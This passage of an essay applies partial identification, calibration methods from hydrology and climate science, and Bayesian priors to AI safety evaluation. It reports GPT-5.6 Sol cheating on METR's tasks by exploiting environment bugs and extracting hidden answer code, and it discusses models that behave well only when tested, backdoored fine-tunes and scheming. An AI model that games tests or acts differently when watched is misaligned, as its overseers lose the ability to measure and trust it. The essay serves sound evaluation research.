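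Santos-Grueiro accepts this about his own experiments, in which he fine-tuned models to remove information about the setting from their internal activations, then used simple classifiers, known as probes, to check whether any remained. He warns that if a probe fails, this shows only that this kind of probe can't easily find the information. In models trained to write insecure code when they saw a trigger, the fine-tuning sometimes suppressed the bad behaviour even though the probe could still detect the setting. So a high I allows a large gap but doesn't guarantee one.

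An upper limit has to come from how the evaluator built the test. Suppose she replays randomly chosen customer requests, and 4% of the replays contain an unmistakable sign of a test while the rest are exact copies. Then the input distributions differ by a total variation distance of 0.04, and the model's behaviour can't differ by more than that. This argument doesn't need the mutual information, I, and it gives a tighter limit. I is about 0.014 nats here, so Santos-Grueiro's formula would allow a gap of 17 percentage points instead of 4. Either way, the evaluator is assuming that she knows every difference between the replays and the originals, including those that only the model would notice.

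### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The evaluation organisation METR (2026) got three very different estimates from one set of runs when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

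On METR's standard setup for agents, Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR counts such runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
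|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none reported |

If the target property is the length of task that Sol can complete within the rules, each cheating run is a missing observation, because it doesn't show whether Sol could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure means assuming that Sol could not, and counting it as a success means assuming that it could. If METR caught all the cheating, its lowest and highest figures are rough estimates of the ends of an identified range. More runs would not make these figures converge as long as Sol keeps cheating.

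Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated would give the right answer if Sol were as good at those tasks as at similar tasks on which it didn't cheat. That may well be false, and discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

The interval of 5 to 40 hours accounts only for sampling error, and it assumes that every cheating run is a failure. The estimates from the other two ways of treating those runs both fall outside it. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" could easily think that the test had ruled out 100 hours.

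METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This sets an upper bound using an assumption from outside the test, as METR openly says. The trend is probably a good guide to most new models, but relying on it would lead METR to underestimate a model that was a sudden leap forward, which is when a measurement would matter most.

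### Whether honest bounds are too wide to use

A developer could reasonably complain that "between 0.09% and 10.09%" doesn't help her decide anything. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested this complaint in a case where they knew the right answers. Norway's statistics agency had surveyed people about their work during the first COVID-19 lockdown, and about 53% of those invited didn't respond. Government records showed the employment and earnings of everyone invited.

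According to the records, 57% of people had a job before the lockdown. Bounds from the survey alone, with no assumption about the non-respondents, ran from 30% to 83%. Dutz and colleagues found that bounds of this kind contained the true value for all six outcomes they checked, but they consider the bounds too wide for most purposes.

The researchers then tried to narrow the bounds. The agency had offered randomly chosen people money to take part, and those who responded only because of the money were more likely to have had a job. It therefore seemed reasonable to assume that people who refused despite the offer were even more likely to have had one. Under this assumption, the bounds were narrower but excluded the true value for all six outcomes. Two standard statistical models, which produce a single number, estimated employment at 77% and 83%. For monthly earnings, one set of fairly weak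 assumptions gave a range of $5,813 to $8,463, but the true average was $3,096.

Dutz and colleagues suggest that some non-respondents saw the invitation and declined, while others never saw it. These two groups seem to have differed from the respondents in opposite directions. When the researchers allowed for both, using the timing of reminder messages as extra data, the bounds became narrower and closer to the truth. So the complaint about width was fair, but a plausible assumption made the results worse, while a better account of why the data were missing improved them. An evaluator who extrapolates from situations that were slightly hard to test to those she couldn't test at all makes a similar assumption.

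Wide bounds can also answer questions that don't require an exact value. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) concludes that between 0.3% and 51% of Italians had caught the virus by 6 April 2020. The same analysis shows that at most 8.6% of infected people had died, so the 12.5% death rate among confirmed cases overstated the fatality rate among everyone infected.

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, apply this idea to AI benchmarks. AgentDojo measures how often attacks on AI agents succeed, and its documentation and code support several ways of computing the rate from the same outcomes. Under the published method, the rate is 20.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Counting only cases in which the agent also completed its proper task reverses the order, with 32.0% for Gemini and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini. But Claude 3.5 has the lowest rate under all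 five methods that Qin and Tong consider, at 1.1% to 3.8% compared with 14% to 67% for the other two, so a buyer who only wants the most resistant of the three doesn't need to know which method is right.

That conclusion depends on which methods are included, since adding more can only widen the range of answers. On BEIR, another benchmark in the study, two of the three pairwise comparisons between systems gave the same result under every method when five were used, but none did when 25 were used.

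Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. If the developer in the coverage example won't release a model with a harm rate above 0.05%, the lower end of 0.09% rules out release, whatever happens in the uncovered situations. If her limit is 1%, which falls inside the range, the overall rate stays below it as long as the rate in the uncovered situations is below 9.1%, or 91 times the covered rate. She only has to defend this claim, which is much weaker than the factor of ten. If she can't, she needs either evidence about the situations her tests left out or a rule for choosing when the range includes both acceptable and unacceptable values.

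## Calibration methods that search the set of fitting models

The range in the coverage example took one line of algebra because only one number was unknown. A fuller account of an evaluation has more unknowns, such as how capable the model is, how often it tries, how it reacts to signs of a test and how many harmful actions the grader misses. With ten or thirty unknowns, the range usually can't be solved for algebraically, and the evaluator has to find its ends by trying candidate values on a computer.

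For decades, hydrologists, climate scientists and cell biologists have written simulators, which are programs that turn a list of parameters into predicted measurements, and adjusted the parameters until the predictions fit the real measurements. They call this *calibration*. (In machine learning, the word usually means that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time.) They typically have many parameters and few measurements, so they are used to finding that very different settings fit about equally well.

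### Fixing one quantity and refitting the rest

To compute a profile likelihood, the analyst sets the quantity she cares about to some value, adjusts all the other parameters until the fit is as good as it can be, and writes down how good that is. Then she moves the quantity to the next value and repeats. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012), in *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, measure the loss of fit at a value v as

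D(v) = −2 ln(PL(v)/L_max),

where PL(v) is the highest likelihood attainable with the quantity fixed at v, and L_max is the highest attainable without that restriction. The values with D below 3.84 form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

In the running example, the quantity to fix is the success rate c, and the only other parameter is w, the share of runs in which the model tries. After 50 completions in 1,000 runs, the profile looks like this:

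| Success rate fixed at (c) | Best-fitting share of runs with an attempt (w) | Predicted completion rate | Loss of fit (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 3% | 11.5 |
| 4% | 100% | 4% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The profile is flat from 5% upwards, because the analyst can always lower w until the product is 5% again. Below 5% she can't bring the product back to 5%, since w can't exceed 100%, and the curve crosses 3.84 at about 3.8%. More runs would steepen the curve only below 5%.

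A closed profile rises past the threshold on both sides of its minimum. Suppose reviewers read 100 more runs and can tell that the model tried in 20 of them. The refitted w must now fit that count too, so the profile has a minimum at c = 25%, and the interval runs from about 16% to 41%.

One-sided profiles are harder to interpret because the cause can be practical (too little data) or structural. The imaginary benchmark on which GPT-5 scored zero gave only a lower limit for the difficulty because there was too little data. The table above also gives a limit on only one side, but the cause there is structural. An evaluator who can't tell which cause applies can generate a very large artificial dataset from one of the fitting candidates and compute the profile again. If the cause is practical, enough artificial data will make the open side of the profile rise.

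Raue and colleagues applied the method to a simulator of how a hormone binds to blood-forming cells. The first experiment left four of the simulator's nine parameters of interest structurally non-identifiable and two practically non-identifiable. They then tried the main alternative, a sampler that draws parameter settings in proportion to their probability given the data and prior assumptions. For one of the practically non-identifiable parameters, most of the samples were more than 60 times larger than the best-fitting value. These samples came from a plateau where the fit was worse but which covered a much larger range of settings. After the researchers added more measurements, all the parameters became identifiable, and the two methods agreed on a value close to the original best fit. A histogram of samples can therefore look like a finding when it mostly reflects the size of the region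 that the data did not exclude.

Safety evaluators care more about predictions than parameters, and Wieland and colleagues describe a version of the method for predictions, the *prediction profile likelihood*. The analyst fixes a predicted value, such as a 30% harm rate in deployment, and finds the parameter settings that best fit the data among those that predict it. The range of predicted values that fit the data well can be narrow even when some parameters are not identifiable.

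To use either version on an AI system, the evaluator needs a way to compute the likelihood of her results for any candidate, quickly enough to refit at every point of the curve. A formula in c and w is easily quick enough. If the parameters are the network's weights, refitting means training. To compute the point at 30% harm, for example, she would train the network to reproduce every test result while causing harm in 30% of deployment-like cases. Santos-Grueiro's fine-tuned Llama was roughly one point on such a curve. A network with billions of weights can probably fit almost any combination of test results and deployment behaviour, so the profile would be flat for nearly every behaviour that the tests left out. The profile becomes informative only if the evaluator restricts the search to networks that ordinary training could plausibly produce.

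### Keeping every setting that fits well enough

Hydrologists have a blunter method that needs no refitting. Beven and Binley (1992), in *The future of distributed models*, start from the idea that, given the errors in a simulator and in its data, different parameter sets may be equally likely as simulators of a catchment (the land that drains into a river). Hydrologists call this *equifinality*. The method, generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation or GLUE, goes as follows:

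1. Choose a range for each parameter and draw a large number of parameter sets at random.
2. Run the simulator with each set and score its predictions against the measurements.
3. Discard the sets that score below some threshold.
4. Weight the survivors by their scores, and use the weighted spread of their predictions as the uncertainty.

Khatami, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses*, used the first three steps on Australian rivers. They drew a million parameter sets for a simulator with 7 parameters and 1.2 million for one with 15. One of their scores was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

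1 − Σ(Mᵢ − Oᵢ)² / Σ(Oᵢ − Ō)²,

where Mᵢ is the predicted flow on day i, Oᵢ the recorded flow and Ō its average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average every day scores 0. The researchers kept every run whose score was within a chosen distance of the best, and then looked at where each surviving run got its water from: rain that fell faster than the soil could absorb it, soil that was already wet, or slow seepage from underground. Runs that match the river equally well can disagree about this.

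Khatami and colleagues found that changing only how runs were scored could change which runs survived, and so which explanation of the river seemed right. To test whether a million random draws were enough, they ran a guided search for the best possible score ten times, and called the random sample insufficient if its best score differed from the search's by more than 0.01. AI evaluators could also check whether their conclusions depend on the choice of score and whether they have drawn enough samples.

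In the running example, a million pairs of c and w drawn evenly between 0 and 1 would include about 30,000 with a completion rate between 4.5% and 5.5%. In those pairs, c runs from about 4.5% to 100%, with a median near 22%. We can't learn anything about the AI model from that median, because it depends on how the evaluator drew the pairs. If the evaluator had drawn the completion rate first, and then drawn c evenly between that rate and 1, the median would have been over 50%, but the range of c would have been the same.

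### Whether the weights mean anything

Researchers have long disagreed about the weights in the last step of GLUE. In 2006, Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini argued that the method is incoherent when hydrologists use it with an informal score instead of a proper likelihood. Martina and Mantovan (2007) restate the complaint, saying that the method, used this way, cannot extract information efficiently from the observations.

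The running example illustrates their concern. The likelihood ratio of a 5% completion rate to a 4% one is 3.4 after 50 completions in 1,000 runs, and about 180,000 after 500 in 10,000. An informal score defined as one minus the relative error in the predicted rate gives the 5% candidate 1 and the 4% candidate 0.8 in both cases, so ten times as much evidence has no effect on the weights.

Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues (2008), in *Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method*, tested GLUE on a rainfall simulator that can be calibrated by ordinary linear regression, so the exact answers are known. GLUE reproduced those answers when it used a statistically valid likelihood, but with informal scores its intervals generally didn't match them. They conclude that an arbitrary likelihood produces arbitrary results, which scientists shouldn't use. They add that most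 applications of GLUE had produced intervals only for the average prediction, and that there is no reason to expect future measurements to fall inside those intervals with the stated probability.

Beven, Smith and Freer (2008), in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, reply that formal Bayesian calibration is a special case of GLUE, suitable for people willing to make very strong assumptions about the errors. The critics assumed in their examples that the simulator's structure was right, which it never is for a real river. When Beven and colleagues made fairly small changes to Mantovan and Todini's example, so that the assumed error model was wrong, the formal method produced "well-defined but incorrect parameter distributions". They admit that choosing between methods for real applications is hard, because nobody understands well enough how much information the data contain.

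I think the critics are right about the weights. A score that ignores the amount of data can't produce probabilities, even though the formal method fails in other circumstances. But Beven and colleagues are right that a proper likelihood is no safer when its error model is wrong, and AI evaluators often use a wrong error model when they treat runs on similar tasks as independent. An evaluator can avoid most of this dispute by using a likelihood that allows for related tasks to discard candidates, then reporting the range of the target property among the remaining ones without claiming that any of them is more probable than another.

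### When the test itself is off

The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001 to put the simulator's own error into the equation:

measurement = simulator prediction + discrepancy + noise.

The discrepancy is the error that would remain if the parameters had their true values and the measurements were perfectly precise. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan later showed the effect of leaving it out, using a simulator that assumes a machine's output is proportional to the effort put in, when friction makes the real output slightly lower. As measurements accumulate, the uncertainty in the estimate of the machine's efficiency shrinks around a value that is too low.

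The same thing happens with an imperfect grader. Suppose that a model takes a harmful action in 5% of runs and the grader misses 40% of those actions, so that the recorded rate tends towards 3%. If the evaluator ignores the grader's error, she gets:

| Runs | Recorded harmful actions | 95% interval | Contains the true 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | Yes |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 2.9% to 3.1% | No |

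The large test gives a precise but wrong answer, even though it uses a thousand times the resources of the small test, whose vague answer happens to be right.

Adding a discrepancy term fixes the false confidence but doesn't recover the 5%. If the grader catches some unknown share s of the harmful actions, the recorded rate is s times the true rate, and the test can't separate these two factors, just as it couldn't separate c from w. An evaluator who knows only that the grader catches at least half can conclude that the true rate is between 3% and 6%. Similarly, a discrepancy term helped Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recover their machine's efficiency only if they also supplied realistic information about the discrepancy.

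### Ruling out what is implausible

History matching began in the oil industry, where engineers look for descriptions of a reservoir that reproduce its production history. It removes model settings whose outputs are too far from the measurements, after allowing for every known source of error. It doesn't look for the best setting or give any setting a probability.

The analyst first runs the simulator at perhaps a few hundred settings and fits an *emulator* to the results. This is a fast statistical approximation that predicts what the simulator would give at any other setting, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. For each setting θ she then computes the *implausibility*

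I(θ) = |z − m(θ)| / √(V_obs + V_disc + V_em),

where z is the measurement and m(θ) the emulator's prediction. The three terms under the root are the variances of the measurement error, the discrepancy and the emulator's error. She discards every setting with an implausibility above 3, runs the simulator again at settings drawn from what is left, fits a better emulator and repeats. The cut-off of 3 comes from a theorem that for any distribution with a single peak, at least 95% of the probability lies within three standard deviations of the mean. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know the shape of the errors.

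Suppose a test gives a completion rate of 5% in 1,000 runs and the emulator predicts 12% for some candidate. The measurement has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 1 point for the emulator and 3 points for the discrepancy. The implausibility is then 7/3.2, or about 2.2, so the evaluator keeps the candidate. Without the discrepancy, the implausibility would be 5.8, and she would reject a candidate that may well be correct.

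With several measurements, analysts often use the largest implausibility among them, or the second or third largest so that one bad measurement can't rule out a setting. Sometimes every setting is ruled out, which is useful because it means that the simulator or the assumed errors are wrong. A search for the best fit can easily hide this, because there is always a best fit. *A Physics–ML Multi-Fidelity Strategy for Earth System Model Parameter Optimization* (Fahad, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent application in which Bonnet and others used emulators and history matching to constrain the parameters that affect clouds, radiation and winds in an atmospheric model.

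For AI evaluation, the emulator is attractive because it reduces the number of resource-intensive runs needed. The discrepancy variance is hard to set because the analyst must judge how far a simplified account of an evaluation can be from a real one. A large enough variance will rule out no candidates.

### The range over all nearly best models

Machine-learning researchers have their own name for equifinality, the Rashomon effect, after a film in which several witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. A *Rashomon set* contains every model in some class whose loss L (its average error on the data) is within a tolerance ε of a reference model f₀, usually the best one found:

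R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε}.

Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici use the Rashomon set to measure how much good models depend on a particular variable. They define a model's reliance on the variable as its loss after shuffling that variable's values among the cases, divided by its original loss. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling leaves the loss unchanged. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set. If it runs from 1.0 to 2.5, one nearly best model ignores the variable and another depends on it heavily. If even the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the variable. They applied this method to predictions of reoffending, to see how much an accurate model might depend on a person's race or sex.

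One can replace reliance with any other property, such as a rate of harmful action. The resulting range looks like a confidence interval but measures something different. Pek and Wu (2017), in *Parameter uncertainty in structural equation models*, compare confidence sets with what they call fungible estimates, which are alternative parameter values whose fit is worse than the best by a fixed small amount. A confidence set reflects sampling error, so it usually shrinks as data accumulate. Fungible estimates show how much the parameters could change if one accepted a fit that is practically as good, and more data of the same kind wouldn't reduce that tolerance. Pek and Wu decline to recommend a particular tolerance and suggest trying several.

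A fixed tolerance suits AI developers, since few would care about a difference of half a point on a benchmark. The hundred BERT copies from the earlier experiment, whose standard scores lay within 1.2 points of each other, are a sample from a Rashomon set with that tolerance. But a sample shows only part of the range of a property's values, and Teney and colleagues had to search for the solutions that ordinary training missed. To find the ends of the range, researchers have to minimise and then maximise the property while keeping the loss under the limit. They can do this exactly for some simple model classes, such as linear models. For a neural network they can only train towards each end, so the true range may be wider than the one they find.

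Applying model class reliance to evaluation awareness requires a dataset that includes prompts with and without the cue that reveals a test. This cue is the natural variable to shuffle. If every prompt contains it, shuffling changes nothing, and every model gets a reliance of exactly 1, even a model that behaves well only when the cue is present.

### A good fit with the wrong parameters

Paul and Proistosescu (2026), in *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*, tested calibration on a problem with a known answer. They used a simulator of a single column of air above the Great Plains, with 31 uncertain parameters that govern clouds, rain, dust and rising air. They ran it with its default parameters and treated the output as measurements. Then they ran it with 100 and with 500 other parameter settings spread over the allowed ranges, used emulators to extend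 each collection to 10,000, and looked for the setting that best reproduced the default output.

The best match for each of the four collections was excellent, with a typical error of 0.01 in the fraction of sky covered by cloud, but the parameters were scattered across their allowed ranges. Each match got two or three of the 31 parameters right, and they were different ones each time. For the closest matches to radiation and cloud data, the average normalised error of the parameters was between 0.3 and 0.4. If that is a fraction of each parameter's range, as seems likely, picking values at random would have been hardly worse. Using longer records didn't solve the problem, nor did using the full development of the clouds over time instead of the average.

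Paul and Proistosescu then used a Bayesian method that keeps many settings and gives each a probability. For the nine parameters with the most influence on the output, the error fell to between 0.1 and 0.2. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because influential parameters are easier to recover and the earlier figure seems to cover all 31. For one parameter, the method also gave a narrow range that was far from the true value. The same simulator had produced the pretend measurements, so confident mistakes like this can happen even with a perfect simulator.

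Wrong parameters sometimes do no harm if the forecasts are right, just as the order of neurons in a layer does no harm. But according to Fahad and colleagues, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology found that equally valid tunings of its climate model can have different climate sensitivities, meaning how much the world warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Climate sensitivity is the number people most want from a climate model, and in the terms used here it is a target property that differs within the compatible set.

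As with Avitan and Golan's method, AI evaluators can check this analysis on artificial test results, this time by testing whether the reported range contains the chosen candidate's true harm rate. If the range often misses that rate, there is no point in running the analysis on a real model.

### Substitutes for retraining a frontier model

All these methods need many candidate models, which is the main obstacle to using them on AI. A river simulator can run a million times, and the single-column atmosphere model takes minutes per run. Full climate models are much slower, but a large institute can still run a collection like the one Paul and Proistosescu describe, which used 263 settings and 2,367 simulated years. Nobody is going to train a frontier model 263 times. Evaluators have three substitutes, and each leaves out something important.

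Researchers can retrain small models with different seeds. The resulting models come from actual training, which is a large advantage over hypothetical ones. But the range of results across a few reruns is a poor guide to the range across all possible reruns. If the results are independent draws from the same process, the chance that the next rerun falls outside the range of the first n is 2/(n + 1). With the three pretraining seeds that Chang and colleagues used for each data collection, that chance is 50%. With a hundred reruns it is about 2%, but this estimate still applies only to models trained by the same procedure.

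It is also unclear how much we can learn about a large model from a small one. Fahad and colleagues had a similar problem when they used 30-day simulations of turbulence to predict which settings would do well over 180 days. Across settings, the short and long results had a correlation of only about 0.37. The short runs were still useful for rejecting bad regions of the parameter space, and the researchers then judged the remaining settings by full-length runs. An AI developer can likewise use small models to reject bad regions, but usually can't afford to test the remaining settings on full-size models.

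Fine-tuned variants of the frontier model avoid the problem of size. An evaluator with access to the weights can train copies to cause as much harm as possible on deployment-like prompts, with a penalty for every change in their test results. This is an approximate search for the most harmful models in a Rashomon set. If it finds a harmful copy with the same scores, the scores alone can't rule out that the original is harmful too. As with the Llama experiment, this doesn't show that the original is at all likely to be harmful. If the search finds no such copy, it may have been too weak. The variants also share the original's pretraining run, so a handful of them will look more alike than independently trained models would, judging by Chang and colleagues' jailbreak results.

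The cheapest substitute is to give up on networks and search a small formula for the scores. Suppose an evaluator describes a model by its success rate c, the share of runs in which it tries during tests (w_T) and in deployment (w_D), and the share s of harmful completions that the grader catches. Then

recorded rate = s × c × w_T, and harm rate in deployment = c × w_D.

A computer can try millions of combinations in seconds. With a recorded rate of 5% and no further assumptions, the deployment rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the evaluator can justify assuming that the grader catches at least 80% of attempts and that the model makes attempts between one and two times as often in deployment as in tests, the range narrows to between 5% and 12.5%. This calculation can be done by hand with four unknowns, but the search becomes useful when there are fifteen and several tests share some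 of them.

The formula is false because real models don't have a single success rate, just as they don't have the single capability assumed in Epoch's index. It therefore needs a discrepancy term, and I expect the small retrained models to be most useful for estimating it. An evaluator could fit the formula to the test scores of fifty of them, use it to predict their behaviour in another setting, and then measure what they actually do there, since they take little compute to run. If the predictions are typically off by 3 percentage points, she has a reason to use 3 points in the implausibility formula instead of a guess. She would still be assuming that the formula is no less accurate for a frontier model. That assumption is weakest for behaviour that small models don't show, such as competent attempts to hide what they are doing.

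## What prior assumptions add when the data cannot decide

A range such as "between 5% and 100%" doesn't tell a developer how likely the bad end is. Bayesian analysis supplies a probability. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, which states how plausible she found each candidate before the test. She multiplies it by the likelihood of the results under each candidate and rescales the products so that they add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. For any two candidates,

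posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A Bayesian calculation returns an answer whether or not the data can distinguish the candidate hypotheses. If two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, their likelihood ratio is 1, so the test leaves the evaluator's odds between them unchanged.

### Two priors and one completion rate

Suppose, in the running example, unlimited runs have shown that cw is exactly 0.05. The evaluator wants to know c, the model's success rate when it tries. Her prior density for c is f(c), and she considers every value of w between 0 and 1 equally plausible, whatever c is.

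To find the posterior, take a thin band of completion rates from 0.05 to 0.05 + δ. For a given c, the completion rate falls inside the band if w lies between 0.05/c and (0.05 + δ)/c. That interval has length δ/c, which is also its prior probability. Each value of c therefore keeps a share of its prior density proportional to 1/c. Values below 0.05 drop out, because w would have to exceed 1. So

posterior density of c ∝ f(c)/c, for c between 0.05 and 1.

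With a uniform prior, f(c) = 1 and the posterior density is proportional to 1/c. The integral of 1/c from 0.05 to 1 is ln 20, so the probability that the success rate is below c is ln(c/0.05)/ln 20. This equals one half when c = 0.05 × √20, so the median is about 0.22.

Another evaluator thinks able models are more common and uses a prior density of 2c. Then f(c)/c is 2 everywhere, so the posterior is uniform between 0.05 and 1, with a median of 0.525.

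| Prior density of c | Median before the test | Median after unlimited runs | Probability that c exceeds 50%, after the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 23% |
| 2c | 0.71 | 0.53 | 53% |

Both evaluators lowered their estimates after the test, but their medians are now further apart. Neither has made a mistake, and further runs would not bring their estimates closer together.

The uniform prior is not neutral. As with the random draws in the hydrologists' method, starting from the completion rate instead changes the median, here to 0.53. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) describes it as natural to set a prior for the identified quantity first, here the completion rate, and then a prior for the quantity of interest conditional on it. With unlimited runs, the completion rate would be known exactly, but the conditional prior would stay the same.

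Economists have studied this behaviour in general. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) cites an example by Moon and Schorfheide in which the posterior is also eventually uniform over an interval that doesn't shrink. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) explains that the data locate a region and the prior alone determines how probability is distributed within it. The paper describes this as reasonable because it lets analysts use any prior information they have.

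The software's output looks the same whether or not the evaluator has evidence for her prior. If her prior puts almost all the probability on values of w close to 1, she will get a narrow posterior around c = 5%, and the plot won't show that the narrowness came from the prior. Even the limits of a prior can matter. Raue and colleagues had no prior information about the parameters of their hormone simulator, so they restricted each one to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵. Without limits, the posterior would not have been a valid distribution, but they warn that such artificial limits can bias the result.

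### Compatible hypotheses can be improbable

Priors are also the best answer to theorems like Santos-Grueiro's, which show that a dangerous hypothesis is compatible with the test results but not how probable it is. If a well-behaved model was a thousand times as probable as its dangerous counterpart before the test, it still is afterwards. An evaluator who can defend those odds may reasonably release the model.

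One possible defence is *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. This bias is clearly strong. Each of the hundred copies of BERT labelled about 84% of new sentence pairs correctly. With three possible labels, they would have got about a third right if every way of labelling those pairs were equally probable after training.

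*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) studied this bias in networks of several designs. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method.) It compared the estimated frequency with which training arrives at a particular function, meaning an assignment of outputs to inputs, with the probability of getting the same function by picking weights at random and keeping only the picks that fit the training data. The two were strongly correlated, and the random picks heavily favoured simple functions with few errors. Details of the training method, such as the batch size, had a smaller effect.

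A prior that favours simpler functions could count against a policy that behaves well only in tests, since such a policy needs an extra rule. If every additional bit in a function's shortest description halves its probability, a rule that takes ten bits makes the policy about a thousand times less probable. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, points out that the claim that simpler functions are more probable can be trivial, because one can define "simple" to mean "probable". But he adds that experiments with independent measures of complexity, such as how far a standard algorithm can compress a function's outputs, apparently support the claim too.

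Nobody knows how many bits the extra rule would take in a frontier model. If the model already represents whether it is being tested, as readings of Claude's activations suggest Claude does, the rule may take very few bits. Inductive bias can also leave a property largely undetermined, as it did with how the BERT copies handled swapped subjects and objects.

Training history can support a prior more directly. In Santos-Grueiro's Llama experiment, anyone who read the training data would have found the rule about preambles. If a developer's records contain no examples that reward harmful actions outside tests, a policy of taking such actions becomes less plausible. But records of a large training run are hard to search, and a grader that misses some violations can reward them without anyone intending it.

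The evaluator can also count how often comparable models had the problem. Suppose that none of 20 earlier models did. If she initially considered every frequency equally plausible, the probability that the next model has it is 1/22, or about 4.5%. Without a prior, the 95% upper limit on the frequency is 14%. This works only if someone checked the 20 models using better evidence than the test in question, because good scores on that test wouldn't establish that they lacked the problem.

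### Models selected for their scores

A developer may have discarded versions of a model that scored worse, or trained the model to score well, so a released model is not a random product of training. Selecting for good scores doesn't rule out the hypotheses at issue, in which the model is dangerous but still scores well.

How much this matters depends on the kind of selection. In an example from Matt MacDermott's post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developer intended. Aligned models pass a test 90% of the time, and misaligned ones pass 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass. A developer who retrains until a model passes will therefore end up with an aligned one half the time.

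If she instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%. He assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test is close in weight space to another misaligned model that passes, so training can remove the failure without removing the misalignment. He admits that this isn't a strict mathematical result, because it depends on the path training takes. If he is right, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 in the first case and about 1 in the second, and the evaluator can't tell from the score which applies.

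Even when the developer only discards models that fail the test, every misaligned model that remains has passed it. If passing depends on the model and not on luck, giving the remaining models the same test again will not change the 50%.

A comment on the post objects that alignment methods probably work or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that none of the developer's methods work, and that otherwise 20% of runs produce an aligned model. The average chance that a run produces an aligned model is still 10%. But if she keeps retraining until a model passes, that model will be aligned only about 35% of the time, because if none of the methods work, a misaligned model eventually passes.

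In practice, the two kinds of selection overlap. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment. A developer who never trained on a particular test may still have trained on something closely related. I think this weakens any prior based on how earlier models turned out, unless their developers selected them in much the same way.

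### The range over a class of priors

If reasonable evaluators can defend different priors, they can report what each one implies. *Robust Bayesian analysis* takes a class of priors, computes the posterior for each and reports the lowest and highest answers.

In the running example, the evaluator could consider all prior densities of the form a·c^(a−1) with a between 1 and 3, keeping the uniform prior on w. This class includes both priors in the table. At a = 3 the median is 0.71, so the robust answer is a median between 0.22 and 0.71, and a probability between 23% and 75% that the success rate exceeds one half. If the class contained every possible prior, the range would again be the whole identified range, from 0.05 to 1. The evaluator therefore has to defend her class of priors, though this is easier than defending a single prior.

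When a quantity is identifiable, more data bring the estimates from different priors closer together. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. Its priors are Beta(α, β) distributions, with α and β each between 1 and 3. Such a prior acts like α earlier heads and β earlier tails, so the posterior mean is (3 + α)/(10 + α + β). The paper gives the range of this mean as 0.31 to 0.38, but α = 1 with β = 3 gives 0.29, and α = 3 with β = 1 gives 0.43. With 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the same priors would give 0.300 to 0.302. In the running example, the range for c would be just as wide after a billion runs, because c is not identifiable.

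The paper applies this idea to language models' success rates on benchmarks. It groups tasks into domains such as coding and subdomains such as Python, and uses results in one subdomain to inform the estimates for others in the same domain. It then weights each rate by how often users would ask for that kind of task, and reports upper and lower curves over a set of priors. The method assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks users bring and that each starts in a fresh session, so it does not apply to agents that carry memory from one task to the next. The resulting range reflects disagreement about the priors but not a change in behaviour between tests and deployment.

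Pass rates on the test prompts depend much less on the prior. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that a few answers per prompt give a usable posterior without making the estimate more sensitive to the prior. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the analysis gives a 0.9 probability that the model answers at least one request unsafely more than 98% of the time.

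### Conservative Bayesian inference

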